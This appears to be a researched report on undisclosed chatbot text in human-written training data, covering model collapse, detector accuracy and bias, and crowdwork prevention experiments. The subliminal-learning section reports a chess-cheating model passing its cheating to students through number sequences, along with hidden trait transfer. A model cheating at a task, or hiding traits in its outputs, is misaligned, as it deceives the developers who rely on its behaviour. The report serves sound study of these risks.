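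The student models mainly picked up ChatGPT's style. The pretrained model wrote a list in 13 percent of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so in 81 percent, close to the 83 percent for ChatGPT itself when asked the same thing again. GPT-4 judged 57 percent of the model's answers to be authoritative in tone before training and 98 percent after. In one example, ChatGPT explained how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. The student's answer also had an overview, a list and a closing summary, but its explanation was completely wrong.

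Gudibande and colleagues think that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use what it learned in pretraining. They warn that if a demonstration states a fact the model doesn't know, the model may learn to guess. But a human expert's demonstration can have the same effect. The researchers didn't train a comparison model on an equal amount of human writing, so their experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT's answers were worse training data than a contractor's would have been. Some of the drop in the Natural Questions score may also come from giving long conversational answers on a test that expects a few words.

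Narrow training worked much better. The two models' scores rose to 22 and 27 when the researchers trained them on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated in the style of Natural Questions. This fits Ren and colleagues' results, since their students also trained and improved on one kind of question at a time. Chatbot answers seem to help most on the kind of task they cover, and much less with general knowledge. The knowledge gap between student and teacher was also unusually large in 2023. A current pretrained model knows far more than those students did, so a chatbot's demonstrations should contain fewer facts it doesn't already know.

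The same student models picked up some of ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text as they trained on more of its answers. That may be welcome, but when contractors use a chatbot without disclosing it, the developer doesn't choose which traits the new model picks up. If contractors paste in refusals from another company's chatbot, the model learns that company's judgment about what to refuse.

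### What happens after several generations

A bigger worry is what happens if models train on the output of models that themselves trained on model output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the resulting decline model collapse. It begins with the rarest material. If a kind of answer has probability *q*, the chance that it is missing from a sample of *M* answers is

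$$P(\text{missing}) = (1-q)^M$$

An answer that one writer in 1,000 would give has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 answers. If it is absent, a model that matches the sample exactly will never produce it, and neither will any later model trained only on that model's output.

To test this in language models, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They had it continue passages from that text, fine-tuned the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. When they used none of the original text after the first round, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from about 20 to 28, which is clearly worse but still far better than the 115 that OPT-125m scored before any fine-tuning. Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some strange passages that it would never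 have produced. The researchers generated the continuations with beam search, which favors high-probability text and so probably speeds up the loss of rare wording.

This experiment replaces the old data at every step. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing it with adding to it. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of equal size for training the next one. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models became steadily worse at predicting the original stories. When the researchers kept all earlier stories and added the new ones, their prediction error stayed level or fell.

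They also proved a similar result for a much simpler case, in which each model fits a line to noisy data from the line before. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds give ten times the error of one. If all the data accumulate, round *i* adds at most 1/*i*² as much as the first, and the total stays below a fixed limit:

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots < 1.65$$

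Having more data explains only part of the benefit. Later models trained on an equally large but entirely synthetic set still got worse, though more slowly. In the simple case, round *i* of this all-synthetic training adds 1/*i* to the error, so the total reaches 2.9 after ten rounds and grows without limit.

TinyStories is an odd choice of original data because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it. The experiment therefore shows the value of keeping the original dataset, not the value of human writing. The image results were less reassuring, since the error still rose slowly as data accumulated and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

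Other work also suggests that collapse is slower than its name implies. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that in a simple model of word frequencies, the time until a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred at the start. A word that occurred 100 times should last about ten times as long as one that occurred 10 times. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later analyses arguing that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and that collapse may be weaker under more realistic training.

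Model collapse from demonstrations would take several rounds. Contractors would have to paste in chatbot text, developers would have to train new chatbots on it, and other contractors would then have to paste in text from those. Each new model would also be pretrained on a vast amount of other text. But a developer who discards its old demonstrations and buys new ones for each model is replacing data rather than accumulating it, which raises the risk, so demonstrations from before ChatGPT are worth keeping.

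### Is a small human share enough?

Shumailov and colleagues also ran a version in which every generation trained on a random 10 percent of the original text, and performance declined only slightly. This is weak evidence that a little human writing solves the problem, because these models trained for ten passes through the data and the others for five. The experiment also used only one small model and one kind of text.

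In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, the original stories' share of the accumulated data shrank to one fifth by the fifth model. According to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), numerous studies have found that adding to the original data instead of discarding it keeps the error bounded, though the error can still be larger than it would be without synthetic data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), a paper on image models, cites a theoretical result that requires "a non-negligible portion of real data", which doesn't specify a percentage. Small shares of real data have been enough in some experiments, but there is no general threshold for demonstrations.

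A model can also avoid collapse and still lose variety. Suppose 3 in 1,000 people would answer a certain kind of prompt in an unusual but useful way, and no chatbot would. A set of 1,000 human demonstrations for that kind of prompt has about a 5 percent chance of containing no such answer. If chatbots write a third of the set, the chance rises to about 14 percent, and if they write nine-tenths, it rises to 74 percent. A model trained on that last set could still work well on average, but the unusual answer would most likely be gone after one round.

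### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A model may also learn something from chatbot text that no reader can see in it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning. They told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on the numbers alone, began to name owls as its favourite animal. The effect appeared when both models came from the same pretrained model, but not when GPT-4.1 wrote the numbers and a Qwen model trained on them.

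Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested a case much closer to demonstrations. They trained a Qwen model to count letters in phrases, then had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. After removing anything related to counting letters or spelling, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 44.1 percent. When the original model answered the same instructions instead, the copy's accuracy was 26.6 percent, so the gain came from something in the trained model's wording. When they trained only part of each network, the copy reached 59.8 percent.

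Models can also pick up unwanted traits from another model's output. In one experiment, a model that cheated at a chess game wrote number sequences, and student models trained on those sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the model without this training. But the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which contain much more information than the text alone, and a contractor who pastes in a chatbot's answer passes on only the text.

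Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. In their experiments, mostly with a Qwen model, the effect was strongest with an addition of moderate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in 12.9 percent when the prompt was empty.

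Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model, Pythia-160M. They also found it between different models, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97 percent of the students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. Among these, the median gain in the probability of naming it was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different random starting weights and a different order of pretraining data, only 19 percent of the students passed that test, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

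Results for larger models also differ. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between an OLMo and a Qwen model in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama model never named cats in 1,000 answers before training. After training on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model, it named them in a few percent of its answers. A Qwen student trained on the same numbers named them in 57 to 80 percent.

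The results for numbers may not hold for ordinary prose, which can carry subtle hints of meaning that numbers can't. The same paper cites work in which preferences passed between unrelated models through natural language, so the results for numbers are a poor guide to the risk from demonstrations.

The risk is probably highest when contractors use the developer's own chatbot and the next model starts from the same pretrained base. Contractors on OpenAI projects, for example, could easily use ChatGPT. But in the counting experiment, one specially trained model wrote every answer. The effect might be much weaker or undetectable if several chatbots wrote a third of the answers and people wrote the rest.

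### Why mind, if developers use synthetic data anyway?

Many developers openly train on model-written text, and Ren and colleagues' results show one good reason to do so. The objection to undisclosed chatbot use is therefore that the developer doesn't know it has synthetic data, not that such data is bad.

A developer that generates its own data chooses the model, the instructions and the temperature. It can avoid models with traits it doesn't want to pass on. It can ask for several answers and keep the best, or discard mathematical solutions with the wrong result. If a fault turns up later, it can find and remove every item that model wrote. The developer lacks this control over undisclosed chatbot text, because it receives one answer of unknown origin, perhaps from a free chatbot, labelled "human expert".

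That label may itself do damage, because a reviewer might check an answer less strictly if they think a specialist wrote it. A confident style can easily hide mistakes, as it did from the crowdworkers in Gudibande and colleagues' study, and checks on synthetic data can miss them too. Ren and colleagues trained Mistral on its own explanations of common-sense questions, keeping only those that picked the right option. It scored 58.6 percent, compared with 68.0 percent when trained on human explanations. The researchers found that many of the explanations they had kept were unsound, and they could trace the problem because they knew where the text came from.

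The developer also overpays. If it buys 1,000 demonstrations at 40 dollars each and chatbots wrote a third of them, it has spent more than 13,000 dollars on text it could have generated far more cheaply, and each human-written answer has cost 60 dollars. If the contractors used a chatbot no better than the developer's own, the new model may learn little from the chatbot-written answers that it couldn't have learned from its predecessor. Gudibande and colleagues note that a model trained by imitation can't get much better than the one it imitates.

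Using text from another company's chatbot also creates legal uncertainty. Providers' terms of use commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the output. A contractor who pastes that output into a rival's dataset may break terms that the rival never accepted, and it's unclear what the provider could demand from the rival. A developer that generates its own data can at least choose a model whose licence allows training on its output.

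Mislabelled answers can distort measurements too. Developers evaluate models by comparing their answers with human-written ones, as Meta did with 180 human-written answers. If a chatbot wrote some of the "human" answers, a tie may only mean that the model is as good as that chatbot.

Finally, the developer may have wanted to know what people would write. The 2019 study that first used the medical summary task examined how people lose or distort information when they pass it on, and researchers can't learn that from a chatbot's summaries, however many key terms they keep. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* advises researchers to ask whether they need data that represents human behaviour, and whether its diversity matters. A developer collecting algebra solutions could answer no to both. But people disagree about what makes a good demonstration of how to comfort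 a friend, tell a joke or explain a local custom. If a third of those demonstrations come from a few chatbots, the developer loses a third of its sample of human judgment, and can't replace it without first identifying the chatbots' answers.

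## Can anyone tell whether a particular text was written by a model?

The best detection software now recognizes nearly every long passage that a chatbot wrote from a plain instruction, but it has more trouble with short texts and with texts that a person and a chatbot wrote together. Even good detectors sometimes flag human writing, which is a serious problem for a contractor whose job depends on the result, though it matters little to a researcher estimating a rate.

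### Why a rate is easier than a verdict

Suppose chatbots wrote 150 of 1,000 submitted texts, or 15 percent. A detector catches 90 percent of them and has a false-positive rate of 5 percent. It flags 135 chatbot texts and about 43 of the 850 human ones, so about 24 percent of the flagged texts are human-written. In the notation used earlier, where π is the true share of chatbot texts, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate,

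$$P(\text{human} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{(1-\pi) f}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.0425}{0.1775} \approx 0.24$$

How often a flag is wrong depends heavily on how common chatbot use is. With the same detector, 64 percent of flagged texts would be human-written if chatbots wrote 3 percent of all the texts, but only 5 percent would be if chatbots wrote half.

A researcher who wants to know what share of the texts a model wrote can correct for these mistakes. The detector flagged 17.75 percent of the texts, and the correction formula brings this back to 15 percent. But the formula can't identify which 43 of the 178 flagged texts are human, and their writers would be wrongly accused.

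Researchers can estimate a detector's false-positive rate from older texts, as they did with the 2021 surveys. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), a study of scientific papers, treats signs of model writing in papers from before language models as detector error and corrects the figures for later papers accordingly.

Researchers can estimate what share of a collection is model-written without classifying any single text. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, did this for peer reviews at AI conferences. They counted how often each adjective appeared in older human reviews and in reviews that a model had generated from the same instructions, then looked for the mixture of the two that best explained the adjectives in the new reviews. Suppose an adjective occurs in 1 percent of human sentences, 11 percent of model sentences and 2 percent of the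 new ones. A mixture with 10 percent model text fits exactly (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2). In that mixture, people wrote 45 percent of the new sentences containing the adjective, so its presence isn't enough to tell whether a particular reviewer used a model.

Using all adjectives combined, the method estimated that ChatGPT had written or substantially modified 10.6 percent of the sentences in one conference's reviews and 16.9 percent in another's. It assumes that human reviewers still choose words as they used to. Xu and Malkin cite evidence that people have started using words that chatbots use often, which would make such estimates too high.

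### How well do detectors work now?

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one based on the language model RoBERTa. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, novels and résumés, and matching passages from four language models. The research organisation Epoch AI later tested the June 2026 versions of the commercial detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words and 297 passages that models wrote from a basic prompt.

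| Detector | Human texts flagged, 2025 test (range across genres) | Human texts under 50 words flagged, 2025 test | Human texts flagged, 2026 test | Model texts missed, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2.5% | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–3.3% | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | – | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 |
| RoBERTa | 31–78% | 29–49% | – | – |

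These results are much better than GPTZero's in 2023, but both tests were fairly easy. Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's cutoff for the 2025 figures on the same texts they used to score it, which makes all the detectors look more accurate. Epoch AI used the default settings, but its human writers were well-known bloggers, fiction authors and scientists, who probably write differently from a tired contractor. Also, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 0.6 percent even with zero false positives in 495 texts. Detectors miss more model text when someone disguises it, between 10 and 18 percent in Epoch AI's test.

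If a detector really catches 99 percent of chatbot texts and has a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, only about 3 percent of the flagged texts in the earlier example would be human. On a project with 10,000 contractors, 8,500 of them honest, checking one text from each would still flag about 42 honest people.

Short texts give a detector less evidence. GPTZero missed between 1 and 13 percent of model-written Amazon reviews under 50 words, depending on which model wrote them, while Pangram missed at most 1.5 percent. GPTZero also missed 44 percent of very short news passages by Claude Opus 4, but there were apparently only nine of those. Jabarian and Imas left Originality.ai out of this test because it did not score some of the short texts.

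Text written partly by a person and partly by a model is even harder to judge. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any original scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After a model had lightly edited such abstracts, Pangram flagged 64 percent and GPTZero 38 percent. Whether these flags are mistakes depends on the rule the writer agreed to. A vendor that bans all chatbot use could call them correct, but it couldn't tell from a flag whether a contractor had asked the chatbot to improve the grammar or to write the whole answer.

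Some detectors offer a "mixed" verdict for such cases, but it is less reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled these essays "AI". GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and lower-confidence verdicts, and Pangram's rose sharply when they counted "mixed" labels. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), detectors do poorly at labelling single sentences when a person and a model take turns often, or when the person has edited the model's sentences. Contractors who work on an answer with a chatbot produce this kind of text.

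### Do detectors treat non-native writers unfairly?

Many data workers write in a second language, so they would be heavily affected if detectors were biased against non-native writers. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) summarizes the best-known evidence of this bias, a 2023 study led by Liang. On average, seven detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 percent of 91 English test essays by Chinese students as machine-written, compared with 5.1 percent of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. About a fifth of the Chinese students' essays were flagged by all seven detectors.

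Liang's explanation was perplexity. People with a limited vocabulary tend to choose common words, which are easy for a language model to predict, and several detectors treated predictable text as a sign of a chatbot. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an experiment that supports this. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, detectors flagged many more of them. The test is imperfect, since ChatGPT had edited those essays.

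The study's results for particular products are now out of date, and later results are mixed. Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech and found no systematic bias in three kinds of detector, though this doesn't rule out a bias in English. The non-native essays were less predictable than those of native schoolchildren. Learners' limited vocabulary makes a text more predictable, but grammatical errors make it less so, and in Czech, with its many word endings, the errors had the larger effect.

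In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on English academic manuscripts by non-native writers. On manuscripts from before 2023, false-positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Four detectors that rely on simple measures of word predictability flagged nearly all of them, while a more elaborate one called Binoculars flagged almost none. The researchers then tested versions that native-speaking editors had corrected. One detector's false-positive rate fell from 16.7 to 7.6 percent, while another's rose from 25.2 to 31.6 percent, although the authors and content were the same.

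Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native writers, so they couldn't measure a gap between native and non-native writers. They also didn't test the commercial detectors above, and one of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. Still, the results show that the choice of detector can matter more than anything a worker does.

Text length may also matter. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, reported that its own detector showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). If this holds for other detectors, it is bad for crowdworkers, since the medical summaries only had to be 100 words long and most survey answers are far shorter. The same paper reports anecdotes of false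 flags on autistic people's writing, but no comparable measurements from earlier work.

A bias of this sort also makes it less useful to check more texts by the same person. Suppose an honest contractor submits 20 texts to a detector with a false-positive rate of 5 percent. If the detector's mistakes were independent, only about one honest contractor in 400 would get five or more flags, and a vendor could reasonably treat five flags as strong evidence of cheating. But if a contractor's plain vocabulary triggers the detector, it will trigger it again in the next text, and the repeated flags will look like a pattern of cheating even though they all have the same innocent cause.

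### Why a classifier for one task did well

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues' classifier for medical summaries was right 97 to 99 percent of the time, while GPTZero caught six of ten ChatGPT summaries. With a sample of only ten, GPTZero's true detection rate could have been anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent, but there are good reasons to expect a classifier built for the task to have done better.

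This classifier had an easier task than a general detector, which has to separate chatbots from people in every genre. It only had to separate two narrow groups of texts about the same 16 abstracts. It had also trained on ChatGPT's answers to the same task, and the researchers note that those answers varied little. The classifier could therefore learn patterns specific to ChatGPT's answers to this request, including some that wouldn't help detect a chatbot-written restaurant review.

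The same narrowness makes such a classifier unreliable on other kinds of text and on text from other models. Al Ali and colleagues trained a simple word-based detector on Czech news, fiction and non-fiction, and counterparts written by GPT-4o. It was right 99 percent of the time on new texts of the same kind. But it missed 27 percent of texts written by a Llama model, and it flagged as model-written 80 percent of university thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The model-written summaries used to train Veselovsky and colleagues' classifier likewise all came from ChatGPT, so it may have been worse at catching workers who used a different chatbot.

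This approach is hard to apply to a collection of demonstrations, which may contain thousands of unrelated prompts with one answer each. A developer could generate several chatbot answers to every prompt for comparison, but would also need answers known to be written by humans, which are scarce for prompts written after 2022.

### What researchers rely on instead

Most researchers who suspect chatbot use don't run a detector. Between August 2025 and March 2026, Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen chatbot use. They gave these reasons for their suspicion, and could choose more than one:

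| Signal | Researchers (of 44) |
|---|---|
| Writing style typical of AI | 28 |
| Unusually fast completion | 28 |
| Overly fluent or generic answers | 19 |
| Great similarity between different workers' answers | 14 |
| Formatting marks left in the text | 14 |
| Close resemblance to known chatbot output | 13 |
| The worker disclosed it | 9 |
| Detection software | 5 |

Forty-one of the 44 had expected chatbot use, and 31 of those had taken precautions. Twenty-one had warned workers about chatbots, 19 had included attention checks, 10 had disabled copying and pasting, and 6 had added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. Half of the 10 who had expected it but done nothing said they didn't know what to do.

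Afterward, 25 researchers excluded the suspicious texts, 12 kept them with a label, 11 analysed them separately and 6 treated them like any others. Seventeen rejected submissions and seventeen blocked workers. Seven reported workers to the platform, seven withheld payment and seven confronted the worker, while thirteen took no action against anyone. Some did several of these things.

The figure of 44 in 100 doesn't measure how many crowdworkers use chatbots, since a researcher counted after seeing just one suspicious answer. It may also be too high for researchers in general, because those who had met the problem were probably keener to answer, or too low, because the other 56 may have missed chatbot use. Researchers with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing were more likely to have seen it (60 percent). Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in the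 survey itself, which had no instruction against it.

Several of these signals are weak on their own. Checking completion times catches people who rush, whether or not they use a chatbot, but in Xu and Malkin's drone survey the suspected chatbot users were no faster than anyone else. Two people also read that survey's answers and judged whether a chatbot had written them. They did not suspect 11 of the participants whom the paste records and self-reports had flagged, but did suspect six others, and nobody knows which judgments were correct.

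Xu and Malkin also counted how often participants left the survey page. A rule based on this count agreed with their main method for 79.9 percent of participants, but a rule that flagged nobody would have agreed for 76.9 percent. A single copy or paste was no better as a sign, since about 31 percent of all participants had at least one.

Asking participants an unexpected question, whom they would like to have dinner with, worked rather well. Sixteen of the 46 suspected users named a scientist or technologist, such as Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, but only one of the other participants did. However, a person could give such an answer without using a model, and 30 of the suspected users named somebody else.

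### Rules for reviewers on OpenAI projects

The contractors who review other contractors' work for OpenAI have to rely on their own judgment. An internal document that Cox obtained forbids them to use GPTZero or any other detection tool because such tools "are not reliable". They are to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They look for repetitive words, too many dashes and other punctuation typical of chatbots, and very fast work. People also post examples in Slack channels and ask one another whether they are AI. One contractor said the answer was usually yes.

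Epoch AI's evidence suggests that the claim that detection tools are unreliable is too broad for a 500-word answer that a contractor copied whole from a chatbot. The claim is easier to defend for the short critiques and ratings that many of these contractors write. But Cox's report gives no error rate for the reviewers, so we can't tell whether they do any better than the software they may not use.

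The advice about patterns makes sense if the clues are independent. Suppose 15 percent of texts come from chatbots, and a certain clue is three times as common in chatbot texts as in human ones. A text with that clue has about a 35 percent chance of being a chatbot's. Three independent clues of this strength raise the chance to 83 percent:

$$\frac{0.15}{0.85} \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \approx 4.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{4.8}{1 + 4.8} \approx 0.83$$

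Repetitive phrasing and an even tone aren't independent signs of model writing, because both can come from someone's limited English. A reviewer who counts them separately will be too confident that a model wrote the text. Showing the example to colleagues doesn't help much if they all react to the same habits.

The document also tells reviewers not to explain their suspicion, because people who know what reviewers look for can hide it more easily. This is a real concern, but the rule leaves an honest contractor with no way to answer the charge. Unlike someone accused of plagiarism, who can at least look at the source they supposedly copied, a contractor accused of using a chatbot usually has no source to examine and, under this rule, isn't told what looked wrong.

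### What a mistake costs, and who pays

A crowdworker wrongly accused of submitting chatbot text can lose the payment for a task and their standing on the platform, and a contractor can lose a whole project. Accepting chatbot text usually does less harm per item, but the harm adds up, and it depends on what the data is for.

Let *m* be the probability that a chatbot wrote a text, *A* the cost of acting against an honest writer, and *B* the cost of doing nothing about a chatbot text. Acting is worthwhile on average when

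$$m > \frac{A}{A + B}$$

In the first example, *m* is 76 percent for the flagged texts. The developer might pay the writer anyway and only leave the text out of the training set. If losing a good answer and keeping a bad one each cost 40 dollars, the threshold for leaving it out is 50 percent, so the flag is reason enough. If dismissal costs an honest contractor 4,000 dollars in pay, and keeping a dishonest one costs the developer another 500 dollars' worth of chatbot text, the threshold for dismissal is 89 percent, so the same flag doesn't justify it. A vendor that considers only its own losses will dismiss people on much weaker evidence, because the contractor bears most of *A*.

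Jabarian and Imas propose that an organisation decide what false-positive rate it can tolerate, then set the detector's cutoff to stay below it. In their test, only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5 percent and still catch nearly all model text. A vendor could use a looser limit for selecting data and a much stricter one for dismissing annotators.

More evidence about how a worker wrote a text would reduce both kinds of mistake, but collecting it intrudes on the worker's privacy. Xu and Malkin told participants in a consent form that they would record their internet addresses, typing, clicks and mouse movements on the survey page. They promised that admitting AI use wouldn't affect anyone's pay, and they paid every participant, including those they suspected of using AI. Hubstaff's desktop screenshots can capture much more, including private messages or a bank balance in another window,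 and contractors who need the income can hardly refuse them.

Typing logs can also protect honest workers. A log that shows an answer being written sentence by sentence, with false starts and corrections, is probably better evidence that a worker wrote it than a detector's score, and it needs to cover only the box where they type. But it helps workers only if they can see it and use it to contest a decision.

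A developer can avoid most of the harm to workers by paying everyone and only leaving suspicious texts out of the data, but this can still distort the data. If false flags fall mainly on people who write plain or non-native English, deleting the flagged texts removes their way of writing from the training set. Velutharambath and colleagues advise researchers to report how they filtered their data and to compare the results with and without the excluded texts. A developer could make the same comparison by training a small model on each version, and could also have someone read a sample of the removed texts.

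## Which collection designs reduce low effort and undisclosed chatbot use?

The best evidence on preventing chatbot use comes from a randomized experiment in 2023. Researchers told some workers not to use a chatbot and also made it harder to use one, and the estimated share of chatbot-written summaries fell from 27.6 to 15.9 percent. Other designs change the task, the writers or the pay, but few researchers have compared them with an ordinary writing task.

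### Nine versions of one task

The experiment is the second study in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. On 23 July 2023, 720 workers on Prolific each summarized a medical abstract of about 400 words, for 10 pounds an hour. The researchers randomly gave each worker one of nine versions of the task, each pairing one of three kinds of request with one of three kinds of hurdle. Each version had about 80 workers.

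Workers who got no request read that the researchers expected high-quality summaries and would inspect some by hand. In the indirect request, the researchers asked for the "best human generated responses possible", in the worker's own words. In the direct request, they told workers not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and warned that they would monitor for it. The hurdles were showing the abstract as an image and disabling copy and paste.

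The table gives the classifier's estimate of chatbot use in each version, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | No hurdle | Abstract as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% (21.0–34.6) | 21.5% (16.0–27.4) | 24.1% (18.3–30.4) |
| Indirect request | 28.5% (21.7–35.8) | 19.8% (14.2–25.8) | 19.3% (14.6–24.5) |
| Direct request | 24.0% (18.6–29.6) | 15.9% (11.9–20.3) | 15.8% (11.8–20.4) |

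Eighty workers are too few for a precise estimate, so the researchers fitted one model to all nine groups:

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{indirect}_i + \beta_2\,\text{direct}_i + \beta_3\,\text{image}_i + \beta_4\,\text{no paste}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *y* is the estimated probability that a chatbot wrote worker *i*'s summary, and each named variable is 1 if the worker faced that measure and 0 otherwise. When the groups are the same size, each coefficient is the difference between two row averages or two column averages. The row averages are 24.4 percent without a request, 22.5 percent with the indirect request and 18.6 percent with the direct request. The column averages are 26.7 percent without a hurdle, 19.1 percent with the image and 19.7 percent without copy and paste.

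The direct request lowered the estimate by about 6 points and each hurdle lowered it by 7 or 8. All three effects were statistically significant. The indirect request lowered it by 2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). There was no significant interaction between requests and hurdles, so their effects roughly add up.

The direct request came with a warning, so the experiment can't show whether workers stopped using chatbots because they were asked to or because they expected to be caught. Workers who already knew of studies that track chatbot use were no less likely to use a chatbot, but knowing about such studies is different from being told that this task is monitored.

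In the first section's simple model of a shortcut, a warning raises *p*, the chance of detection as the worker sees it, while a hurdle raises *s*, the time the shortcut takes. The timing data are consistent with this. Across all versions, workers who admitted using a chatbot finished sooner than the others, but in the versions with a hurdle, chatbot users did not finish significantly sooner by any of the three measures of chatbot use.

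### How large was the real effect?

The classifier's mistakes may make the effect look smaller than it was. In the first Prolific study, its false-positive rate may have been as high as 9 percent. If the estimates here contain the same error, the true share fell from about 20 to about 8 percent, a cut of more than 60 percent instead of 42. This correction is rough, because the table adds up probabilities and the 9 percent is a count of flagged texts. But if workers who had read a warning edited the chatbot's text more heavily, the classifier probably missed more of it, which would make the effect look larger than it was.

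Self-reports alone would have been misleading. Without a hurdle, the direct request cut the share of workers who admitted using a chatbot from 15.8 to 3.0 percent, while the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6 to 24.0 percent. The request seems to have reduced workers' willingness to admit chatbot use much more than it reduced the use itself. Consistent with this, only 11 of the 31 workers with near-certain evidence against them admitted using a chatbot. A company that bans chatbots and then asks its contractors whether they comply will probably overestimate how well the ban works.

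When the direct request was combined with the block on copy and paste, nobody showed the near-certain evidence of chatbot use. But this measure is also flawed, because one of its two signs was a trace in pasted text, which can't appear when pasting is disabled.

### What the measures cost

Workers who were directly asked not to use AI wrote summaries that kept fewer of the abstract's key terms. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports a drop of 5.8 percent, which probably means percentage points. Chatbot summaries keep more key terms than human ones, so less chatbot use would itself cause some drop. But the preprint reports a similar drop, 6.2 percent, among just the summaries that the classifier labelled as human. The researchers suspect that workers who had just read the request were reluctant to copy phrases from the abstract. If so, keeping fewer key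 terms doesn't necessarily mean that the summaries were worse.

None of the measures significantly changed how similar the summaries were to one another. This is expected, because a fall in the chatbot share from 28 to 16 percent hardly changes average similarity.

Disabling copy and paste also prevents collectors from logging pastes, which were one of the best signs of chatbot use in these studies. Blocking pasting therefore makes sense for collectors who can't or won't check individual workers. A vendor that reviews its contractors' work anyway may learn more by letting them paste and recording it.

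### When the block produces worse answers

Xu and Malkin tested similar measures in their 2025 drone survey, one on each platform. On Prolific, a separate page at the start explained that the researchers needed the real opinions of real people and asked participants to agree to answer without AI. None of the 50 participants who saw this page were suspected of using a chatbot, compared with 4 of the 50 who didn't see it. The sample was too small to show an effect, because even the best possible result, zero suspected users, wouldn't have been statistically significant. If the request made no difference, all four suspected users would still land in the same group about 12 percent of the time.

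Researchers who had suspected 83.7 percent of participants on Mechanical Turk of using a chatbot disabled copy and paste for 51 others there. They estimate that at least 27.5 percent of these 51 may still have used one. The two figures aren't comparable, because the first relies heavily on paste records and the second on the researchers' reading of each answer and its log.

In 29.4 percent of cases, participants answered open-ended questions with "yes" or "no" or something unrelated, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. For another 13.7 percent of participants, the typing record was missing, which suggests they had interfered with the page. Xu and Malkin advise researchers to leave copy and paste enabled, though they think blocking them may work better on other platforms.

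Getting useless answers instead of chatbot-written ones may be worthwhile when collecting demonstrations, though not in an opinion survey, where both are equally bad. A reviewer can reject a useless answer like "traffic jam" in a second, whereas a fluent chatbot answer is likely to end up in the training set. But a developer who pays for every submission, or who needs a fixed number of good answers, then has to buy replacements for the rejected ones.

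### Which hurdles still work?

Presenting the text as an image was already becoming outdated as a safeguard when the researchers wrote up their results. They ran the experiment in July 2023, when workers had to extract the 400 words from the image before giving them to a chatbot. In September, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could take images as input, so workers can now upload the image itself. Using an image may still deter people who would use a chatbot only if it took no effort, but there is no reason to expect another drop of 8 points. It also excludes blind workers who use a screen reader.

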